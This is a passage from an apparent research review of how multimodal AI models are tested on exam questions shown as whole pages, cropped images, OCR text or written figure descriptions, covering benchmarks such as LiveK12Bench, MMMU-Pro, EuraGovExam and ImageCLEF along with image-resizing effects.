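The same checks cast doubt on the page score of Qwen3-VL-8B, even though it is 53.6% in both places. A score of 53.6% is not possible on 200 questions either, and the model's adjusted score is only 36.5%. A right answer of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) counts in full, and each doubling of its length takes off about a tenth of a mark. At the default limit of about 32,000 tokens, a right answer still counts for 0.69. Even if every right answer had reached that limit, a page score of 53.6% would have given an adjusted score of about 37%. The true accuracy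 was probably not far from that.

Some evidence supports the higher figures. The team also calculates a score that weights questions by their points and gives credit for each correct part. For most other models, this score is a few points below accuracy on the pages. GPT-5's score is 44.1, which fits this pattern if its accuracy is 50.4% but not if it is 38%. The team may have mixed results from two runs. The paper also has two different sets of error counts for a group of questions outside the page results.

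The GPT models lost a larger share of their marks on whole pages than the Claude models did, because they started from lower typed scores. The points lost, however, don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that whole pages hurt the GPT series most, with an average drop of 33.7% in accuracy. In their main comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini lost 34.2 points on average, and the two Claude models lost 35.3. With the lower page scores and the four-subject baseline, both pairs lost about 31 points.

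No corrected version of the paper appears to exist. The public release includes the questions and the code but no model answers or scores, so nobody can recount the results. The scoring code can use a label for the Complex Layout Set, but the dataset's listed fields don't include one, so another team would first have to find out which 200 questions belong to the set.

### Why GPT-5 fell from 79 to 53

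In the paper's abstract, GPT-5 scores 79 out of 100, but only 53 when the marking also covers its reasoning and efficiency. The stricter marking caused this drop, though a reader could easily attribute it to the page images because the abstract's next sentence mentions complex layouts.

The overall exam score gives equal weight to the answer and the reasoning. The graders look for three kinds of error in the model's working:

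- It misread the facts or conditions in the question.
- It assumed something that the question does not support.
- It drew a conclusion that does not follow.

Each kind of error takes three points off the reasoning mark. A model that answers a five-point question correctly but makes one such error gets five points for the answer and two for the reasoning, which average 3.5. If the answer is wrong, the model gets nothing for either. Other measures assess efficiency by marking down long answers or cutting them off at a limit.

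To check the grading panel, the team had two PhD students look for errors in a sample of the same work. The panel's judgments matched the students' about 90% of the time, while the two students matched each other 93% of the time.

This kind of marking lowers scores even when people have prepared the questions. In chemistry, GPT-5 answered 59.3% of the typed questions correctly, but its exam score was 44.2. On the Complex Layout Set, which combines strict marking with whole pages, its exam score was 29.9, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 46.8. The abstract's figure of 53 therefore does not measure how well GPT-5 does with unprepared pages.

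### Other tests that use whole pages

LiveK12Bench and the Korean Earth Science study appear to be the only exam benchmarks that give models whole pages and then mark their answers. People took the pages apart first for two of the benchmarks that sound similar: a Japanese dataset that Takami and colleagues write "preserves real exam layouts", and *EuraGovExam*, whose annotators avoided OCR to keep each question looking as it did in print.

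Some newer benchmarks use whole pages but test a different task. *MathDoc* (2026) tests whether a model can extract the questions from noisy scans of maths papers. Under its grading instructions, an extracted picture of a question is unusable if it is missing a corner of a diagram or the end of a sentence, but some extra white space is not penalised. The model is in effect doing the preparation that people do for other benchmarks, but it does not have to solve the questions.

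In *HG-Bench* (2026), a model receives the pages of a student's handwritten homework in order. For each question, it must give the page number and draw a box around the student's answer, with smaller boxes around the steps inside it. The boxes must leave out the printed text and the teacher's marks. A model that does this well could help mark homework, but its score is no evidence that it could do the homework.

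### Results for newer models

The newest models in the LiveK12Bench results date from February 2026. Nobody appears to have published whole-page LiveK12Bench results for later models, including those that got full marks on typed questions from Korea's university entrance exam in November 2026.

The closest evidence is Jung's newspaper test of that exam, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes. The model received only the official PDFs and a short request to solve the maths and English questions, with no crops, typed questions or question numbers.

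If the AI did most of the maths from images of the pages, as it reported, it passed something very close to a whole-page test. But it could also run code, and it used Python to check two probability questions. The PDFs also contained text, which may have been enough for the English paper.

The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right. It left two blank and gave a wrong answer to one about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. According to its later response, it had answered that question without completing a reliable calculation and could not tell whether it had misread the diagram.

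These results suggest that the best models have improved a lot on ordinary exam pages since LiveK12Bench appeared. They are weaker evidence about pages with complicated layouts, because Korean maths papers contain few figures.

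## What happens when a single question is shown as one picture?

Many exam benchmarks use single-question images, so the model has to read the print but not find the question. Ga and Chang's 20-question exam was too small to show whether reading from these images lowers scores. A 2024 comparison uses 1,730 questions.

### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

*A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMMU, a set of 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. The questions cover 30 subjects and come as typed text with separate images.

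Models could answer some of the questions without the images. One question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Llama 3 70B, which accepts only text, replied that it did not see the image, then picked the right option from the usual order of the stages.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test harder. They had four text-only models try each question ten times without its images, and dropped the question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. They then raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people checked them in two rounds.

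Finally, annotators turned each of the remaining 1,730 questions into a picture. They displayed the question on a simulated screen and took a screenshot or photo, varying the background, font and text size. MMMU-Pro therefore contains every question twice, once as typed text with separate images and once as a single picture.

### How much did the picture cost?

Yue and colleagues report that models scored between 16.8 and 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. This drop combines the effects of all three changes, not just the effect of reading from pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the changes are added one at a time, from left to right.

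| Model | MMMU | Filtered questions | Ten options | One picture | Lost to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 21.8 |

Adding answer options lowered GPT-4o's score more than twice as much as showing the question as a picture did. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the typed and picture scores with ten options, so only half of the picture's 4.3-point effect is included in GPT-4o's total drop of about 17 points.

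A matched comparison isolates the effect of showing the question as a picture. GPT-4o answered about 74 fewer questions correctly in that format. VILA's score fell to 14.1%, close to the 12% or so that random guessing gets with these options.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether models do better if they write out the question before solving it. Across 13 models, transcribing the question raised picture scores by less than one point on average. The largest gain was 3.2 points, and two models did slightly worse. The published picture scores include this step; without it, GPT-4o's loss would have been 4.6 points.

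The researchers infer that capable models already read the text well, and GPT-4o's transcripts matched the originals at 92.3% by a measure that counts single-character edits. But writing out a question can't correct a symbol that the model has misread. The result shows that this instruction can't replace human typing, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from misreading.

MMMU-Pro also lists human expert scores of 73.0% for low performers, 80.8% for medium performers and 85.4% for high performers. No human took the new test, so Yue and colleagues estimated these scores from the answers that 90 experts had given to the older MMMU questions. They kept the correct answers that came with written working and credited only a small share of the rest.

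They then used the same human scores for typed questions and for pictures, assuming that people do equally well with both. That is plausible for a clear screenshot, but it means the scores can't be used to measure how the picture format affects people's performance.

### Has the gap closed?

The best models now score close to 90% on what leaderboards call MMMU-Pro, but these leaderboards mostly publish one score per model, and readers need two to tell whether the gap has closed.

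Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6%. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores are so high. But it used typed questions with four options, the easiest version in Yue and colleagues' paper, so its results don't measure how well models answer questions shown as pictures.

On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 1,730 questions with ten options each for this test, so it covers only half of MMMU-Pro.

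The official MMMU-Pro leaderboard shows only an overall score unless the reader expands the column. That score averages the test's two halves, so it can hide a large gap between them. In the 2024 results, VILA-1.5-40B and LLaVA-NeXT-72B averaged 25.0 and 25.1, but VILA scored 21.8 points lower on the picture half than on the other half, while LLaVA-NeXT scored 11.8 points lower.

Picture scores exist for some small models. Wizwand's *Multimodal Understanding on MMMU-Pro Vis* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists 57.5% for Vero, a model with about eight billion parameters, and 53.1% for GPT-5 nano. Both are above GPT-4o's 49.7% from 2024, so models have improved at answering questions shown as pictures. The page doesn't list scores for typed versions of the questions for comparison.

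A typed score from another leaderboard isn't a fair comparison for a picture score. GPT-5 nano scored 70.9% on Vals AI's leaderboard, almost 18 points above its picture score, but the typed questions had four options and the pictures had up to ten. GPT-4o's score fell 10.7 points when the number of options rose from four to ten in the same format.

Nobody appears to have published both typed and image scores on the same questions for the leading models of late 2026. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) comes closest, comparing typed text with the same text shown as an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points with the image, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. These two models are less than two points apart on Vals AI's typed questions, so a high typed score is a poor guide to how well a model reads pictures.

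Images don't always lower scores. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, models did better with images than with plain text on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The gap between image and text scores therefore seems nearly closed for some models and material, but the newest models could still differ as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 did.

### Questions written across photographs

MMMU-Pro's prompts tell the model that the image contains a multiple-choice question. In *VoQA*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2025) tested models by giving them only the picture.

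The researchers took five existing sets of questions about images, including everyday photographs and school science, and drew each question onto its image like a watermark. Software chose a spot where the text would be readable and hide little of the picture, and picked a colour with enough contrast. They left out very long science questions because the text would have been too small to read. This produced more than 134,000 test items.

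Four open models, TinyLLaVA, LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and BLIP-3, did much worse when the question was part of the picture than when they received it as text. In many of their replies, the models did not try to answer the question. For example, one picture shows a road construction site with the question "Where will these things eventually be seen?" written on it. BLIP-3 reported that the image had this text on it, and LLaVA described the road signs and barricades.

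Jiang and colleagues then added a prompt telling the models to find the question in the image and answer it. This helped only a little, so the missing instruction can't explain most of the loss. They also trained the models further to write out the question, then a fixed marker word, then the answer. This helped more, and accuracy rose noticeably on most of the five sets.

These results are weak evidence about current exam scores, because the models were small even by 2025 standards and a watermark on a photograph is harder to notice than a printed exam question. But the results do show that a model can read the words in an image without treating them as something to answer, a failure that typed questions can't reveal.

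### Civil-service exams in five regions

*EuraGovExam* uses pictures of real exam questions but still tells the model what they are. It contains more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. People cropped every question by hand and left it in its original language. If a crop cut off part of a table or an option, they redid the crop or dropped the question.

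Under its three rules for image-only input, models receive no typed question text, may not use OCR or any other tools, and all get the same short instruction. The instruction identifies the image as a multiple-choice exam question and specifies the wording of the final answer.

The team tested 28 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 87.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 85.8% and o3 with 84.3%. GPT-4o got 42.0%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, got 44.7%. Random guessing would get 23.7%.

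Some models scored well below that, including Llama 3.2 11B at 12.8% and one version of LLaVA at 7.2%. The team attributes these scores to guessing, but guessing would have scored higher. The scoring script marks a reply as wrong if the final answer is missing or in the wrong form, so these models probably often failed to give a usable answer. Their scores partly measure whether they can follow the instruction.

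A model's scores varied more by region than by subject, with about 2.5 times the variance on average. Gemini 3 Pro got more than 96% of the Taiwanese questions right but only about 30% of the Japanese ones. The team points to vertical text, mixed scripts and the small pronunciation guides printed beside Japanese characters, and concludes that newer models still struggle with Japanese documents.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same company, got 87.6% of the Japanese questions right from the same pictures. The test also limits the length of replies, and a model that reaches the limit before writing its last line gets no mark for that question. Gemini 3 Pro may have lost many marks that way. The team has released the models' outputs, so other researchers could check.

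The exams differ in difficulty and subject mix as well as in script, so any of these could contribute to the regional differences. All 28 models got the same 50 questions wrong, and 30 of these came from India. The team suggests that some may be extremely hard to read, but a mistake in the official answer would produce the same result.

*EuraGovExam* has no typed version of its questions, so its scores can't show how many marks models lose because the questions are pictures. A model that scores 87% might score the same on typed questions, or the two scores might differ by ten points. The team acknowledges that it can't separate misread characters from misunderstood diagrams, and proposes a future experiment that adds OCR text alongside the images. Competitors in another exam test have already tried this.

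### Adding the text back

EXAMS-V is a collection of 20,932 school exam questions in 11 languages, each stored as one image. The research competition ImageCLEF built its 2025 exam task on it. Entrants received pictures of questions and had to return the letter of the right option. They could prepare the input however they liked, and some also gave the model text extracted from the pictures with OCR software.

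*ContextDrift at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning* (Krazheva, Markova and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came first in both English and Bulgarian. On 400 Bulgarian practice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 78.75% right from the pictures alone and 88.75% with OCR text added. About 85% of these questions had no figure, so the picture format mostly added the task of reading the print.

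Adding OCR text did not consistently improve the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores. Its best Bulgarian result, 97.25%, came without OCR text. In English, the text raised its score by up to 1.7 points in some set-ups and lowered it by up to 2.0 in others.

The amount of reasoning affected scores far more than the lack of a transcript did. Given only English pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 57.9% right when Krazheva and colleagues limited its reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and 79.0% with a limit of 8,192. A low score on pictures may therefore come from a tight reasoning limit rather than trouble reading them.

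The winning entries scored 89.65% in English and 90.50% in Bulgarian on the competition's test questions, which came as pictures. These are not image-only scores, because the prompts also included OCR text and the dataset's notes on each question, such as its subject and whether it had a figure.

In the 2026 competition, the same kind of help lowered scores. The multiple-choice test had 1,117 pictures in six languages. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, came third with 71.1%. When they added OCR text to the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 68.2% to 55.4%, and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 57.7% to 51.0%.

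They had told the models to treat the text only as supporting evidence. But the text often contained repeated fragments, broken formulas and incomplete option labels, and its reading order did not always match the picture. These errors apparently misled models that could already read the picture.

The way Basem and Christlein collected answers may have made this worse. For most of their models, they compared how likely each letter from A to E was to be the next token, without letting the model reason in writing first. A model tested this way can't work through a conflict between the transcript and the picture before answering. They also shrank each picture to 768 pixels on its longest side, about a third of the width of Ga and Chang's crops, so small print may have been hard to read.

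Neither competition entry compares pictures with text that a person typed and checked. OCR text can help a model that reads images poorly, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash in Bulgarian, but it also introduces errors, so a test that includes OCR text measures the OCR software along with the model.

### What the crop still does for the model

None of these tests measures whether a model can find the question on a page, because the edges of the picture show where the question begins and ends. Whoever made the picture has also included any instructions or passage the question needs.

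The model doesn't have to separate the question from neighboring ones, either. MMMU-Pro's varied backgrounds add visual clutter, but not other exam questions with their own numbers and options. VoQA comes closer to requiring this, because the model has to locate the question within a larger scene, but each scene contains only one question.

Showing a single question as one picture removes some errors completely. If GPT-5 took the velocity graph in its LiveK12Bench answer from a neighbouring question, cropping the image to one question would have left that graph out and prevented the mistake.

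Finding the question on the page may also affect a model's score more than reading it. In Ga and Chang's small test, cropping the page to a single question raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than typing the question out did. A benchmark made only of single-question images would have missed the gain from cropping.

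## Can a written description of a figure give away part of the answer?

A model that receives a question as a single image has to interpret the figure itself. A written description removes that step and may also state something the examiner wanted test-takers to work out.

Anyone who describes a figure has to select the parts that matter, measure them and name them. An exam question may test any of these skills. The description "a thermometer showing 37.5 °C" answers a question about reading a thermometer, and "a piece of granite" answers a question about identifying rocks. It is harder to notice when the selection of details gives away the answer. If a question asks which of twelve countries on a chart has an unusual birth rate, a description that mentions only one country has more or less answered it.

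### One graph, three descriptions

Suppose a physics exam shows a graph of a toy car's position against time. The curve passes through 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The test-taker must decide whether the car is standing still, moving at a steady speed, speeding up or slowing down. It is speeding up, because it covers 1 metre in the first second, then 3, 5 and 7 metres in the next three.

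The table shows three ways to describe this graph and what each leaves for the model to do. The last column gives another question an examiner might ask about the same graph.

| Description | How is the car moving? | How far does it go in the last two seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| **Points:** "Time runs from 0 to 4 s, position from 0 to 16 m. A smooth curve passes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16)." | Work out that the distances are growing | Subtract 4 from 16 |
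| **Shape:** "The curve rises from left to right and gets steeper." | Know that a steeper curve means a higher speed | Impossible |
| **Trend:** "The car speeds up throughout." | Copy the answer | Impossible |

The statement of the trend gives the model the answer. With the description of the shape, the model still has to apply the physics, but the description singles out steepness, the one feature that matters here. Even the list of points helps, because the describer has already read every value off the axes, and the model can find the answer by subtraction without knowing what a steep curve means.

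Whether a description gives too much or too little information depends on the question. "The car speeds up throughout" gives away the answer to the first question but doesn't help with the second. A vaguer description, such as "a curve showing position against time", would make both impossible to answer, because the curve could bend either way.

Someone who has seen the question before describing its figure, as in *BLUEX v2*, may unintentionally pick out the details that help answer it. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4's exam figures was to transcribe them "as objectively as possible", which would allow listing the points on a graph but not stating the trend.

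### Captions in Brazil's university entrance exam

Researchers can measure the effect of captions on a real exam by having a model answer the same questions with the figures and with descriptions of them. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (Pires, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) did this with the ENEM, Brazil's main university entrance exam. GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, an early multimodal model that is now long out of date, answered the multiple-choice questions from 2022 and 2023 in three versions: without the images, with the images, and with captions in place of the images.

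| Exam | No images | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 2022 (44 questions) | 54.55% | 61.36% | 61.36% |
| Mathematics 2023 (44 questions) | 54.55% | 65.91% | 75.00% |
| All subjects 2022 (179 questions) | 72.63% | 79.33% | 81.01% |
| All subjects 2023 (179 questions) | 80.45% | 86.03% | 89.94% |

The captions came from the official exam booklet for candidates with visual impairments, which contains descriptions for a reader to speak aloud. Pires and colleagues edited these descriptions, for example by removing spoken cues such as "open quotation marks" and turning spoken formulas back into symbols. They supplied tables as text with simple layout marks instead of using the booklet's descriptions.

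These describers presumably tried hard not to give away answers, because real candidates' marks depended on the booklet. Their captions are therefore a better test than descriptions written just for an AI benchmark. But even a careful caption has to put a figure's labels and values into words, so the model doesn't have to find them in the image.

In 2023 mathematics, the model got 29 questions right with images and 33 with captions, so the nine-point gain comes from four questions. Even if the captions fixed four answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. In 2022 mathematics, the model got 27 right with either.

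The results for all subjects are a little more convincing. Across both years, the model got ten more of the 358 questions right with captions than with images. It scored higher with captions on five of the eight subject papers and the same on the other three. But readers can't tell how likely this difference is to be luck without knowing how many individual answers changed in each direction.

Pires and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision could be better at interpreting images. A benchmark that used only captions would have hidden this weakness. It would also have made a model without vision look better than one with it. The text-only GPT-4 scored 90.5% on the 2023 exam with captions, while GPT-4 Turbo with Vision scored 86.0% with the actual images.

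Captions didn't help every model in every subject. In three of the eight papers, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older text-only model, got one or two fewer questions right with captions than with no figures. Differences this small may mean nothing.

### When the question already describes its figure

Some figures add no facts to their question. For example, if the text of a question about a block sliding down a slope gives the angle, the mass and the friction, the drawing only helps a student imagine the scene.

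In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System on Multisubject Physics Concept Inventories*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 concept inventories, in up to 35 languages, submitting each screenshot three times. Concept inventories test whether students understand basic ideas, such as force or electric current. The team labelled every question by whether it had an image and whether a student would need that image to answer, and compared the resulting groups.

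GPT-4o answered 81% of questions correctly when there was no image, 79% when there was an image it didn't need, and 49% when it needed information that was in the image but not the text. Adding an unneeded image therefore seems to have done little harm.

A complete written description would turn a question that needs its image into one that doesn't. The 30-point difference between these two kinds of question suggests that such descriptions could raise the score of a model like GPT-4o substantially, but it isn't an estimate of the gain because the two groups contain different questions. The ones that need images may also involve harder physics or come more often from languages that GPT-4o handles badly. Nobody in this study rewrote an image question in words and retested it.

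The results for individual inventories are consistent with this. GPT-4o averaged 71% on the inventories in English, but only 55% on one about graphs of motion like the toy car's and 32% on one about pictures of quantum wave functions. Kortemeyer and colleagues note that students don't typically share this difficulty with images. A published student average on the motion graphs was 59%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's score, although GPT-4o beat the student average on most inventories.

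### What text leaves out

A transcript of a figure's words and numbers may be much less useful than the figure itself. *HakushoBench* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 2,053 charts, tables and infographics from Japanese government reports. Annotators wrote one question about each image and had to make sure nobody could answer it from the question alone.

The team tested a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, with the same questions and three kinds of input:

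- With the original image, it got 42.6% right.
- With OCR text from the image, it got 28.2% right.
- With only the question, it got 6.1% right.

The OCR text recovered about 60% of what the image added. It could supply a country's name or a printed percentage, but ordinary OCR doesn't record which bar is taller, which line is dashed or which region of a map is red. Annotators had marked 897 of the questions as depending on fine visual details such as colour or shape.

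This evidence comes from machine OCR, which doesn't select or interpret anything. A person describing the figure could write "the red line overtakes the blue line in 2015", which might help a small model more than the image does. The test also prompted models for a direct answer. When the team prompted Qwen3-VL 8B to reason step by step, its score with images rose to 58.6%, but they didn't report an OCR score with that prompt. Stronger models have far less trouble with the images, and Gemini 3 Pro got 93.9% right.

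Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, studied diagrams, where most of the information is in the connections. They put 720 questions about 240 flowcharts to Qwen3.5-122B. A typical question was which boxes come directly after box D. The model received the image, a text version that it had extracted from the image, or the data behind the diagram, which lists every box and link.

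The model that extracted the text had no access to the question, so it couldn't favour details that led to the answer. This removes one source of leaks, but it also means the text may leave out details needed to answer the question.

The model got 87% right from the underlying data, 27–29% from the image, and 23% from the extracted text. The image score is a range because 11 replies were missing. Using the underlying data as a "description" of these diagrams would have roughly tripled the model's score compared with using the image.

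Some of this difference came from leaked answers, because the underlying data included names for links that the pictures didn't always show. On 124 questions, the correct answer was "connectedTo", a label in the data for links that often had no label in the image. The model got 123 of these right from the data and none from the image or the extracted text. Even a model that read diagrams perfectly could not reliably have produced that exact label from the image.

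Without those 124 questions, the model scores about 85% with the underlying data and 33% with the image, so most of the gap remains. On the remaining questions, the data probably helps mainly because the model doesn't have to trace arrows between boxes. The two text versions also format the lists of links differently, which may have affected how easily the model could use them.

Extracted text did work on another set of diagrams. Zhang and colleagues generated 541 flowcharts of computer programs and diagrams of logic circuits, and asked the model what the program or circuit would output. Once the model had retried extractions that were cut short or had formatting errors, accuracy with text was close to accuracy with images, and both were near the maximum. Retrying barely helped on the first set of flowcharts, where the text was often readable but wrong.

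The team also changed individual links in the underlying data to see how much a single error matters. Changing one link the question depended on reduced the main model's accuracy to almost zero, while changing an irrelevant link made little difference. A description that gets 39 of 40 links right can still make a question unanswerable, and a reader who checks the description as a whole could easily miss the error.

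### Medical images in words

In medicine, naming what an image shows can amount to making the diagnosis. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exam question with a head scan of an injured patient. The candidate must pick the one false statement out of five about the condition in the scan.

Four of the statements describe an epidural haematoma, which is bleeding between the skull and the tough membrane around the brain. One of them mentions its characteristic lens shape. The false statement gives the cause as torn bridging veins, which cause a different kind of bleeding. If a radiologist described the bleed as "lens-shaped", a candidate could match that to the options without being able to read a scan.

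A clever candidate may not need the description, because four of the five statements agree with each other and the fifth doesn't. Any test of image descriptions therefore also needs a version with neither image nor description, to measure how many answers came from the rest of the question.

Pokrywka and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with and without images on questions from Polish exams for specialist doctors and dentists. On the 140 questions that depended mostly on the image, the model scored 54.3% without the image and 73.6% with it. Guessing would get 20%. More reasoning raised the score without images by 11 points, but the score with images by less than two points.

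Human candidates scored about 70% on questions both with and without images. GPT-5.6 scored 77.8% on image questions and 86.7% on text-only ones. A specialist's written findings might close some of that nine-point gap, but the team didn't test them, so the study can't show how much a description would raise the score.

Other kinds of text can also raise scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, which used a diagnostic quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), adding clinical text to the images raised models' accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points. Clinical text gives information about the patient that a doctor would normally have too, so the gain is not evidence that someone had described the image and given away the answer.

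### How Microsoft's diagnostic system received its scans

Microsoft's system MAI-DxO attracted attention for diagnosing difficult cases much more accurately than doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, described how the system worked. *Science* published the study in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good...* (Yildirim, 2026).

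The team tested the 2025 version of MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO started with a short summary of each case and could then ask questions or order tests. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, had the full case file and answered in plain language. When MAI-DxO ordered a scan, such as a chest scan, it got a written account of the findings instead of the image.

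The opening summary sometimes included a finding from an image. One summary describes a 52-year-old man with a fever and breathing trouble, and reports that imaging showed "pulmonary opacities" (cloudy areas in the lungs). Someone had already looked at the images, noticed the cloudy areas and decided they were worth mentioning.

To prevent leaks, Nori and colleagues didn't allow the Gatekeeper to interpret results or offer hints. It revealed a finding specific to one disease only if MAI-DxO ordered the exact test for that finding. If the case file had no result for a test, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible one, so that a missing result wouldn't reveal that the test was irrelevant.

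The Gatekeeper also had the final diagnosis, so its replies could have given hints. Physicians reviewed 508 replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. That is good evidence against obvious leaks. The replies still removed the need to interpret the images, since an objective finding such as "a 3 cm mass in the left lung" is what a radiologist has to spot.

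The 21 doctors in the comparison used the same text chat, so they didn't see the scans either. They averaged 20% accuracy, while the standard version of MAI-DxO reached 82%. This gap can't be due to image descriptions giving the AI information that the doctors lacked. But the text format may have suited the AI better, because doctors normally examine patients themselves and may be used to looking at a rash or an X-ray instead of reading about it. The doctors also couldn't use search engines or reference material.

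The result is evidence of how well MAI-DxO chooses tests and reasons from written findings, which is a realistic part of the job for a generalist who receives a radiologist's report. It doesn't show that MAI-DxO could find the same mass on the scan.

Microsoft tested diagnosis through text, which was common. Saab, Webster and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* that most tests of AI in diagnostic conversations had used language alone, even though patients can send images in an online consultation.

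### Translating olympiad problems

People sometimes translate the wording of a question as well as its figures. Google DeepMind reported that people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand into formal mathematical language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted them. A computer can check every step of a proof written in such a language. But the language allows no ambiguity, so the translator has to decide exactly what each phrase in the problem means.

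Unlike "the car speeds up", a translation need not give away any of the solution, but it does save the system from working out what the problem means, which can take a contestant some effort. In one of the 2024 problems, a snail crosses a board with hidden monsters, and the solver has to turn this story into mathematics before proving anything. The two systems solved four of the six problems, but not that one.

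In 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems, working directly from the official statements in ordinary language with no human translation. The systems and the problems both changed between the two years, so the scores can't show how much translation had helped in 2024.

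## Why do models lose marks on unprepared pages?

A model can lose marks on an unprepared exam page for several reasons. Software may shrink the image until the print is hard to read. The model may misread a word, use a figure from the wrong question, or misread the right figure. It may also read everything correctly but reason less carefully than it would about typed text. No study has separated all these causes on one exam, but several have isolated one or two.

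### How much of the page reaches the model?

OpenAI publishes rules for how its software resizes images before a model receives them. For GPT-4o, the software first scales a large image down to fit within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. If the shorter side is still above 768 pixels, it scales the image down until that side is 768.

Ga and Chang's Korean exam pages were 3,509 by 4,963 pixels. The first resizing step reduces them to 1,448 by 2,048, and the second to 768 by 1,086, which is about 5% of the original pixels.

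Ten-point type, a common size in print, is about 42 pixels high at 300 dots per inch (a point is 1/72 of an inch, and 10 ÷ 72 × 300 ≈ 42). Shrinking the page to 768/3,509 of its width reduces the type to about 9 pixels. The Korean words for galaxy (은하) and meteorite (운석) begin with syllables that differ by one short stroke, which would be only a pixel or two long at this size. This may have contributed to GPT-4o mistaking a question about galaxies for one about a meteorite.

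The table applies OpenAI's rules to the same page and to an average crop from the Korean study, which was 2,200 by 1,400 pixels.

| Image and model | Size after scaling | Height of ten-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Page, GPT-4o or GPT-5 | 768 × 1,086 | 9 pixels |
| Crop, GPT-4o or GPT-5 | about 1,207 × 768 | 23 pixels |
| Page, GPT-5.2 | 1,448 × 2,048 | 17 pixels |
| Page, GPT-6 Astra on "high" detail | about 1,335 × 1,888 | 16 pixels |
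| Page, GPT-6 Astra by default | 3,509 × 4,963 | 42 pixels |

Cropping a question makes its print two and a half times as large for GPT-4o, even if nobody enlarges the crop. GPT-4o also turns the full page and the crop into the same number of tokens, 1,105, so five questions on a page share the tokens that one question gets in a crop.

It is hard to tell how much this lowered scores in the Korean test, because GPT-4o scored close to chance in every format. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from cropping, but OpenAI's rules don't apply to it.

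Shrinking may also have lowered GPT-5's score on LiveK12Bench, the Chinese whole-page test, because GPT-5 uses the same resizing rule as GPT-4o. But GPT-5 mini uses a different rule and scored even lower.

The problem largely disappears with OpenAI's newest models. GPT-6 Astra divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and by default keeps the original size if there are no more than 30,000 squares. The Korean page needs 17,160 (110 × 156), so it keeps its original size. But the "high" setting, despite its name, limits the image to 2,500 squares and therefore shrinks the page.

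Besides resolution, OpenAI warns of difficulty with rotated text, text in non-Latin alphabets such as Korean and Japanese, and graphs whose lines differ by colour or by dashes and dots.

### Blurry diagrams and blurry text

ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reports that its model Seed1.6-Thinking scored 648 out of 750 in the science track of the 2025 gaokao, using the papers set in Shandong province. The team had found the papers online, and many of the biology and chemistry diagrams were blurry. When the team repeated those two subjects with sharper images, the total rose to 676.

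The article reports a gain of 30 points, but the totals differ by 28. The two subjects are worth 200 points together, so the model gained about 14% of the available marks.

Sharper images may not explain all of the improvement. The article describes the second run as using combined text and images, and ByteDance Seed attributes the improvement to that combination. But the first run also included both, so it is unclear what changed besides the sharpness. The team didn't report a second attempt with the blurry images, which would have shown how much the score varies between runs.

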